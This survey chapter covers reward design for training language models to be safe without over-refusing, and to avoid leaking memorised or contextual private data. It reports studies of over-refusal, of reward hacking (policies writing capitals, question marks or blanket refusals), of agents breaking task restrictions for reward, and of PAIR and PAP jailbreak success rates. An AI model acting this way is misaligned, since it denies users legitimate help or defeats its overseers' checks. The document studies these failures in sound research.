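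Toxicity results from different years were already unsafe to compare. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the 2022 results for PPO and Quark beside a toxicity probability of 2.6% for DPO. Its figure for untreated GPT-2 Large is 25%, less than half the 52% that Lu and colleagues measured. It is unclear whether a change in the classifier or in the sampling caused this difference, but it is so much larger than DPO's apparent lead over Quark (2.6% against 3.5%) that the lead is not meaningful.

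## Rewards for refusing, complying and answering safely in chat assistants

A toxicity classifier can score a sentence without seeing the prompt, but an assistant's answers are harder to score because the same words can be right for one request and wrong for another. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to someone who wants to poison a neighbour, but it is useless to a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. Researchers call it over-refusal when an assistant declines a request it could have answered safely, and a reward that only penalises harm encourages it. Since 2024, developers have moved from rewarding correct refusals towards rewarding the most helpful answer within safety limits.

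### Rules turned into a reward

OpenAI had trained its reward models on human annotators' judgments of when an assistant should refuse. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a preference usually means collecting new labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of the human safety labels with written rules.

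They broke OpenAI's policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader, itself a language model, reads the prompt and the answer, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$. Some further numbers estimate how likely the answer is to be ideal, mediocre or unacceptable overall. The reward adds all of these to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

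$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Some requests call for a brief refusal, and some, such as questions about methods of self-harm, call for a gentler one. The model should simply answer others, including borderline ones such as a request to classify a hateful text. Each type of request has its own rules for ranking answers, so a refusal can be ideal for one prompt and unacceptable for another.

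To find the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues took pairs of answers in which the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$, and minimised the average of

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose a user asks how to fill a neighbour's flat with toxic gas. The helpfulness scores below are invented, and the grader gives every proposition a probability of 0 or 1. The weights start at −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for complying.

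| | Helpfulness | Reward at first | Reward with −3.7 for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal that calls the user evil | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Full instructions | 1.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

The order is correct at first, but the instructions score only 0.3 below the rude refusal, so that pair adds 0.7 to the loss. Changing the weight for complying to −3.7 widens the gap to 1. With an ordinary weighted sum, the developer has to guess how large a penalty will outweigh the helpfulness score. Here, fitting the weights determines the penalty, and a developer who changes the helpfulness model can repeat the fitting on a laptop in a couple of minutes.

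The pairs came from a language model, which wrote four answers of specified kinds for each of 6,700 prompts, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. As the grader, OpenAI's largest model judged 94% of the propositions correctly and its smallest 44%. Policies trained with weaker graders were about as safe, but they refused more harmless requests.

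### Measuring safety and over-refusal together

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4, all trained with PPO. The first used only the helpfulness reward, the second added safety comparisons from human annotators, and the third added the rules. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers also used prompts from two public sets. They took 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests with alarming words, and they kept the 198 that their policy covered.

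| | Safe answers, human judges | Harmless requests answered, human judges | Safe answers, WildChat | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

The WildChat figures come from the guard model Llama Guard 2 and the XSTest figures from GPT-4, neither of which supplied the training reward. Like the human judgements, they show that the rules made the model slightly less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. Mu and colleagues summarise this balance with an F1 score, which for two percentages $a$ and $b$ is $2ab/(a+b)$. On the human judgements, it is 97.1 with rules and 91.7 with human safety data. But the model with no safety training scores 95.8, so a high F1 score doesn't mean that a model is safe enough to release.

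The mix of training prompts also affected the policy's behavior. With more requests that the model should refuse and fewer that it should answer, the policy became safer but also refused more harmless requests. These results are from 2024, but later methods still depend on the mix of prompts.

### A guard model as the scorer

Alibaba's Qwen team tested a safety reward based on Qwen3Guard, a guard model, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard recognises refusals and labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that the harmfulness depends on context. In the guard-only version of the reward, an answer earned 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise.

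The team trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that can either answer at once or think first. They trained it only on harmful prompts, using GSPO, a method related to GRPO. Before training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy would have learned little from those prompts.

The guard-only policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing more than 95% of the time. Its reward made a one-line refusal worth as much as a safe and informative answer, and the refusal is easier to write. The team therefore designed a hybrid reward, which uses a score $h$ from a separate helpfulness model:

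$$R = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that, for some prompt, a safe, informative answer scores 2, an unsafe one scores −10, and the policy's attempts to answer are safe with probability $q$. The average score of an attempt is then $2q - 10(1-q)$, or $12q - 10$. A refusal scores −5, so trying to help scores higher on average only if $q$ is above about 42%. Refusing therefore remains the better option for prompts that the policy can't reliably answer safely.

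The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. WildGuard (another guard model) and Qwen3-235B (a much larger language model) judged safety separately. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to general requests, AIME tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA tests science. All figures are percentages.

| | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
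|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answering at once** | | | | | | | |
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| **Thinking first** | | | | | | | |
| Before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
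| Hybrid reward | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

As measured by WildGuard, the hybrid reward raised safety from about 60% to over 97%. Qwen3-235B, however, rated about one answer in seven unsafe without thinking and one in six with it. The two judges' ratings agree for the guard-only policy, whose refusals are easy to assess, but differ for answers meant to be both safe and informative. A policy trained on one guard model's labels may also have learned wording that another guard model misclassifies.

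The refusal figures are hard to interpret because the report doesn't separate harmful prompts from benign ones. If the 96.6% covers the whole test set, the guard-only policy refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. The hybrid policy's 5.3% could mean that it hardly ever refused a benign prompt, or that it refused about half of them and almost no harmful ones.

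### From judging requests to judging answers

The hybrid reward scores a curt refusal about the same as one that offers useful alternatives, and a slightly too detailed answer about the same as complete instructions for making a weapon. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for all its GPT-5 models, scores these cases differently.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains the need for safe-completion training with two prompts that ask for the same electrical calculations for setting off a firework charge at a distance. o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which is phrased a little more suspiciously. The answers would have been equally useful to an arsonist, but o3's training had focused on the user's apparent intent. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the innocent-looking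 version, so a professional with an honest purpose gets less from it than from o3. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, $h \times s$, and gives credit for well-explained refusals and safe alternatives. Both scorers read only the prompt and the final answer. The safety scorer applies OpenAI's written policy for the relevant subject, such as privacy or illicit activity, and gives minor violations a score between 0 and 1.

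OpenAI also rewrote the policy on illicit activity so that the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may now describe in general terms how car thieves work. Intent still matters when it is clear. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

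### Two comparisons of safe-completion training

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training, with one trained for refusals and the other for safe completions. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

Each model wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A language model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked every answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

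In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts is a poor measure of how much real assistance the model gave, because a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points by adding a sensible suggestion to its refusal.

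The one regression was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained model. A model trained to give useful answers can reveal too much where a flat refusal would have been safe. OpenAI's researchers think these extra failures were probably minor.

To check such claims, they had a language model rate the severity of every unsafe answer. With safe-completion training, a smaller share of the unsafe answers was rated moderate or high in harm, rather than low or negligible. A smaller share doesn't prove that there were fewer severe answers, though. If a model gives 4 severe unsafe answers and 6 minor ones, 40% are severe. If it gives 10 more minor ones, the share falls to 20%, but there are still 4 severe answers.

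Human ratings deal with this problem because they cover all the answers, not just the unsafe ones. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared the answers from each pair. They applied their own idea of safety and didn't see OpenAI's policy.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
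| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. The share for GPT-5 Thinking was half that for o3. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion model in both pairs when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

The controlled pair is good evidence that the new training made answers more helpful without making them less safe overall. It doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because safe-completion training also uses different examples in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

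The production pair shows larger improvements. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which were harmless but resembled dangerous ones, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was no safer on these prompts than the refusal-trained one, although its safe answers were about half a point more helpful. GPT-5's greater safety in biology may therefore come from other differences from o3, such as a better understanding of what makes an answer dangerous. OpenAI's researchers suggest that more capable models learn safe completion better. The results are consistent with this, but two pairs of models are too few to confirm it.

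### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Safe-completion training applies one formula to every prompt. A developer who knows which training prompts are harmful can use different rewards for the two kinds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, did this with harmful prompts and "sensitive" ones, which sound risky but are harmless. An example of the latter is "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" Qwen3Guard decides whether an answer is safe and whether it complies. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a sensitive prompt, safety earns 0.5 and complying another 1.0, which gives these totals:

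| | Harmful prompt | Sensitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer that complies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe answer that complies | 0 | 1.0 |

A bare refusal of a harmful prompt receives the maximum reward, so this reward doesn't encourage safe partial answers. It also depends on correct labels. If a harmful prompt were mislabeled as sensitive, the unsafe answer would receive twice the reward of the refusal, and training would teach the policy to give that answer.

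The policy isn't given the labels, so it has to learn which prompts are harmful. Suppose prompts of a certain kind are harmful with probability $p$, and complying with a harmful one is always unsafe. Refusing then earns $0.5 + p$ on average and complying earns $1.5(1-p)$, so refusing earns more when $p$ is above 40%. Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. In groups that contain only these two kinds of answer, the division makes the gap between refusing and complying equally large for harmful and harmless prompts, which moves the threshold to about 50%. The mix of training prompts influences $p$, which explains why Mu and colleagues could make a model more or less cautious by changing the mix.

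Wang and colleagues also add a separate document of safety rules, with 107 entries, that the model can choose to consult while reasoning. They first train the model to imitate worked examples, then use reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, and the last column averages four other tests of over-refusal, including XSTest.

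| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Refusals on four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Imitation made the model much safer but also much more likely to refuse, and reinforcement learning then removed many of the needless refusals. Over-refusal averaged 6.0% across the five tests both before and after training. The model improved on OR-Bench, which also supplied the sensitive prompts for training, but on the other four tests it refused more than twice as often as before. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Qwen3Guard supplied the reward and also judged all the tests, so the safety figures may be too high.

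Reinforcement learning made the model consult the rules more and more often, so in a side experiment Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.1 points for each consultation on a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting the rules on such prompts. A likely cause is the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies a small penalty when the answers otherwise earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer in a group of answers, which kept the rate of consultation stable.

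### Rewarding reasons for a refusal

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 500 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. Their method, Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment, also showed the model examples of how to reason about similar requests during training. The reward was −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing after some reasoning. The algorithm was REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as the baseline and a KL penalty of 0.01.

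Jin and colleagues tested the models with two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacking language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works, and in PAP the request comes with a persuasive pretext. The model Deepthought-8B reasons before it answers.

| | PAIR attacks that succeeded | PAP attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 88.0% |
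| Llama 3 8B after training | 20.4% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought-8B before training | 84.0% | 48.7% | 88.8% |
| Deepthought-8B after training | 76.2% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

The models became harder to attack, though three in four PAIR attacks still worked on Deepthought-8B. Over-refusal didn't get worse, but the improvement on XSTest was only 1.1 percentage points, or about three of 250 requests. Models trained instead with supervised learning on a stock refusal also resisted PAP attacks well, but they refused many more harmless requests.

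Over-refusal stayed low, which is surprising because a policy that refused everything after a line of reasoning would have earned the maximum reward in training. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty and the preference for reasoned refusals. The small amount of training probably helped too. Qwen's guard-only policy, also trained only on harmful prompts but with at least 13 times as many examples, ended up refusing nearly everything.

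The reward for reasoning is easy to exploit because it only checks that some reasoning is present. Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning was generally sound whenever the model refused, but longer training might change that. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a stricter check. On harmless prompts, it rewards reasoning that identifies the request as harmless, and also rewards agreement between that reasoning and the final answer.

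*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for exploring harmful lines of thought, as long as its final answer is safe. The idea is that a model that has considered how a request could lead to harm can better judge whether it will. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest over-refusal of a wide range of models, without a loss of safety. Qwen's team instead penalised unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers. Which approach is better depends partly on whether users can read the reasoning.

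### Penalising needless refusals directly

Another option is to subtract points when the model refuses a harmless request. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for a model that handles images and text and can ask the user for clarification before answering. In early experiments, the over-refusal penalty and the safety reward had about the same weight, and the model alternated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. Making the safety weight much larger solved the problem. Such alternation is plausible when refusing and complying earn nearly the same reward on ambiguous prompts, because a small change in the policy's risk estimate can then change which option is better.

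Safety and usefulness conflict less when the model can always do the task within the rules. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies AI agents on tasks that they can finish properly or by breaking a restriction. The untrained agent finished safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone reduced this to 25.0%, because breaking the rules earned reward. With a penalty for violations added, the trained agent finished safely in 91.7% of attempts and did more useful work than before training. Refusing had no advantage over doing the job properly in this setting. The situation differs when a user asks a chat assistant for something that no permitted answer can provide.

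### What OpenAI reports in late 2026

OpenAI has kept the safe-completion approach. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as before, and the card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still has a section on safe completions. The main measure in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within policy. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so OpenAI measures over-refusal separately. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer excessive or judgmental caveats. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates aren't typical of everyday use.

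The card doesn't give a formula for the reward, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety. OpenAI says changes to its grading during reinforcement learning are one reason GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The right response now depends on the user as well as the request. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users under 18. The company still measures how often the model refuses to give unsafe help when faced with jailbreaks in biology, violence and cybersecurity.

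A new version of a model can stop refusing harmful requests that the previous version refused. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks. One of its benchmarks asks for help in evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout.

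## Penalties for revealing private information

A language model can expose personal information in two ways. It may recite details memorised in pretraining, such as a stranger's email address. It may also give the wrong person something from the conversation or the user's files, for instance by mentioning a diagnosis in an email to the user's employer. A guard model can easily miss both, because an address or a diagnosis isn't harmful text in itself. To score privacy, a developer needs to know what the training data contained, or who will read the answer and why.

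### Reciting the training data

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, trained GPT-Neo models not to repeat their training text. GPT-Neo is an early open model family whose training data is public. Kassem took 15,000 passages from that data, gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and had it write the next 50. Kassem used PPO to reward the model for writing something different from the real continuation.

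The simplest reward was 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. In one example, a passage gives a woman's street address and phone number. A copy that changes only the street name has a BLEU score of about 85, so it would earn about 15 points, while an exact copy would earn none. A filter for exact matches would miss the altered copy, even though it still contains her phone number.

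The policy tried several shortcuts. Early in training it wrote the same text in capitals, or changed a single word or number. Later it replaced whole phrases, as Kassem had intended, but with too much training it produced question marks or repeated one word. The best balance came from a reward that used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts with the help of another network. The difference in this table is 100 minus the BLEU score:

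| | Difference before | Difference after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 59.6 | 67.7 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| 1.3 billion | 34.2 | 53.2 | 2.18 | 2.64 |
| 2.7 billion | 27.2 | 61.8 | 1.92 | 4.46 |

Kassem counted a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score reached 75. For the largest model, memorised continuations fell from 1,036 to 321 on a test set of 1,500 passages. Policy-gradient training hadn't included those passages, so the policy had learned to depart from memorised text in general.

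Perplexity more than doubled as a result. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because Kassem measured perplexity with the original model, which predicts memorised text unusually well. Almost any other continuation would have a higher perplexity.

Perplexity also doesn't measure the harm of false statements about people. When the prompt is a woman's name followed by "lives at", Kassem wanted the policy to replace her real address with an invented one. This protects her address but makes a false statement about her, which declining to give an address would avoid. The reward also treats all words alike, so a policy could reword a passage thoroughly and still leave the phone number in place. The passages in the 2023 study included code and news and weren't labeled for personal data, so the study doesn't measure how much private information the training removed.

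### Harmless training that makes memories easier to reach

A task reward can increase this kind of leakage even when the reinforcement learning data contains no private information. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (August 2026), Zhang and Mireshghallah report training three models on 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, any other non-empty answer 0.1, and an empty answer 0. They used GRPO without a KL penalty.

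One test checked, before and after training, whether the models could produce 200 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of messages from the collapsed energy company. It excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. A second test counted the real addresses a model listed when the request named nobody.

| | Addresses recovered, before | Addresses recovered, after | Listed unprompted, before | Listed unprompted, after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
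|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370, or from 31 addresses to 74. The refusal rate stayed the same, so a greater willingness to answer can't explain the increase. On the two Qwen models, refusals fell by five or six percentage points, which may explain some of the change.

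The models were also not simply guessing more. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested 100 invented people with invented Enron addresses, and recall of these addresses stayed at zero throughout training. Of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed unprompted, 82.0% were genuine before training and 82.2% after. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no downward trend, but the test had only 60 questions.

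The likely explanation is that rewarding the recall of obscure facts makes other stored facts easier to retrieve too. However, the training task may be closer to the test than the word "harmless" suggests. The paper's sample question asks for a named person's date of birth, so although the data contained no email addresses, at least some of it rewarded the policy for recalling a personal fact about an individual. Training on arithmetic might not have the same effect.

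The reported figures come from the point in training when recall was highest, so they somewhat overstate the results of a typical run. The evidence covers only one type of personal data from one company. A KL penalty might also have limited the change.

Adding a privacy penalty to the same factual questions would do little. Answers to those questions don't contain email addresses, so every answer would get the same privacy score and the advantages wouldn't change. The developer would have to include prompts that draw out personal data. They would also need a separate leakage test, because a release check based on refusals and general ability could easily miss leaks.

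### Judging whether a detail suits the setting

For details in a user's own files, a list of forbidden information doesn't work. An assistant that books a medical appointment has to share the patient's name and may have to share her medical history. Sending the same history to her employer would be a serious breach. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. Five things describe a flow:

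- the sender
- the recipient
- the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms and purpose of the exchange, such as confidentiality or consent

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a reward. GPT-4 wrote 729 short scenarios, each with a task and a set of personal details. It marked some details as required for the task and others as restricted, and picked out keywords for both. The policy sees the details mixed together without the marks. It first reasons about which ones to share and then writes its answer, which earns:

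$$R = \frac{\text{required keywords present}}{\text{all required keywords}} - \frac{\text{restricted keywords present}}{\text{all restricted keywords}}$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The researchers trained six small models with GRPO on 590 of the scenarios and called the method CI-RL.

Suppose a scenario has four required keywords and four restricted ones. An answer earns 0.75 if it includes all the required keywords but leaks one restricted keyword, or if it leaks nothing but leaves out one required keyword. An answer that includes all eight keywords earns 0, as does one that includes none.

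On the test scenarios, every model became better at including all the required details without leaking private ones. Mistral-7B did this in 24.5% of cases before training and 73.4% after, while Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 37.5% to 50.0%.

PrivacyLens is a harder test in which an AI agent takes actions such as sending an email. It has human annotations and longer contexts. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results for four models. "Prompt" means instructions to reason about contextual integrity, and helpfulness is scored from 0 to 3.

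| | Leakage: original | Prompt | CI-RL | Helpfulness: original | Prompt | CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Leakage fell by 17 to 19 percentage points on three models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B it didn't fall at all. That model was by far the least helpful, and an agent that often fails to do its task has fewer chances to reveal anything. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) also reports leakage among helpful answers only. For Llama this dropped from 38.9% to 29.4%, so training did improve the answers a user would want to send. On all four models, though, about three in ten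 helpful answers still leaked something.

Keywords miss indirect disclosures. If "diabetes" is restricted, an answer that mentions someone's insulin injections reveals the condition without losing any points. Lan describes the reward as easy to audit but coarse, and suggests replacing it with a trained reward model or a language model judge. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning but takes its norms from legal standards.

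Instructions can also reduce leakage without training. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker is a set of instructions that makes a model list each flow of information and approve or withhold it before acting. It cut GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%. GPT-4o is much stronger than the models in the table, so this doesn't show that instructions beat training in general. But a reward for contextual integrity ought to do at least as well. Live tests can also be harder than static ones. With an ordinary privacy prompt, the leakage of OpenAI's o3 rose from 17.4% to 24.3% when it used real email and note-taking tools.

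### Three penalties for one small leak

The CI-RL reward subtracts leakage from usefulness, so a useful enough answer can offset a leak. Three other studies use different formulas. Let $L$ be the share of private details that an answer reveals.

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, square the leakage:

$$R = G - 5L^2$$

Here $G$ is 1 if a judge considers the answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

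Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, give the same score to every answer that leaks:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if anything leaks} \\ E^{a} \times B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$E$ is the share of essential details that the text keeps, $a$ is an exponent between 0 and 1, and $B$ is a factor that penalises length.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, count helpfulness $H$ against an answer once anything leaks:

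$$R = \begin{cases} -\min(L^{0.5} + H^2 + b_1,\ 1) & \text{if } L > 0 \\ b_2 + (1-b_2)H^2 & \text{if } L = 0 \end{cases}$$

The offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ are settings that the developer chooses.

Suppose a user asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and her files contain ten private details that the landlord has no reason to know. An excellent letter reveals one of them, that she has just lost her job. A plain letter reveals none of them but explains the problem less well. A vague letter reveals the job loss and barely mentions the boiler. Suppose also that only the excellent letter passes the judge in *Privacy-R1*. The table uses $H$ for the share of essential details in *Need to Know*, with $a = 0.5$ and no length penalty, and $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 0.3$ for *PrivAct*.

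| | Excellent letter, one leak | Plain letter, no leak | Vague letter, one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, $L$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Helpfulness, $H$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic penalty | **0.95** | 0 | −0.05 |
| Any leak gives −1 | −1 | **0.77** | −1 |
| Helpfulness counts against a leak | −1 | **0.55** | −0.33 |

Because of the squaring, revealing one private detail in ten lowers the reward by only 0.05 points. The leaking letter would still score higher than the plain one if the judge's helpfulness score of 0.6 for the plain letter also entered the formula unchanged. With a weight of 5, the penalty doesn't outweigh a good answer's helpfulness until the answer has revealed about 45% of the private details. The other two formulas rank the plain letter first but differ on the leaking letters. *PrivAct* scores the excellent leaking letter below the other one, because a policy shouldn't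 be able to trade private information for helpfulness.

### Asking an outside model for help

*Privacy-R1* and *Need to Know* address the same problem. A user has a small, trusted model on her own device and wants help from a more powerful model run by another company. The system has to decide how much of her query to send.

In *Privacy-R1*, the policy is a small network that routes each sentence of the query either to the outside model or to the local one. Hui and colleagues first trained it to imitate a cautious rule, which keeps any sentence with personal information on the device. They then applied PPO with the quadratic penalty. These are the results on medical queries with invented personal details, using Qwen2-7B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the outside one:

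| | Answers as good as the reference | Personal details sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model, full query | 91.5% | 100% |
| Outside model, personal details removed | 72.3% | 0% |
| Local model only | 60.1% | 0% |
| Router before reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Router after, penalty weight 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| Router after, penalty weight 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |

At the default weight of 5, reinforcement learning quadrupled the router's leakage but made the answers much better. At a weight of 20, it raised answer quality and reduced leakage. With the default weight and other local models, quality on these queries ranged from 75.3% to 89.5% and leakage from 5.1% to 18.2%. On a set of general queries, quality ranged from 62.5% to 86.1% and leakage from 4.5% to 25.0%. The weakest local model led to the most leakage on both sets, because keeping a sentence on the device harmed the answer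 most with that model.

Hui and colleagues justify the quadratic penalty by comparing it with a linear one. With the linear penalty, the router sent out more than 80% of the personal details on 16.2% of queries, compared with 1.1% for the quadratic penalty, while average quality was nearly the same. The formulas don't explain this result. At equal weights, the linear penalty is larger for every partial leak. Under either penalty, a router that leaks 80% of the details loses at least 3.2 points, while a good answer earns only 1, so an ideal router would avoid such leaks. The difference may come from how training went, or from a different weight in the linear version. The researchers acknowledge that their router may still leak when the gain is large enough, and they advise against using it where a guarantee is necessary.

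In *Need to Know*, the policy rewrites the whole query. Whether a detail should stay depends on the task. A peanut allergy matters if the user wants ideas for hiking snacks, but not if she wants a script for renaming files. Huang and colleagues labelled the essential and the unnecessary private details in 3,167 queries and trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. A detail counts as leaked if all its main words appear in the rewrite, or if its meaning does, as measured by BERTScore.

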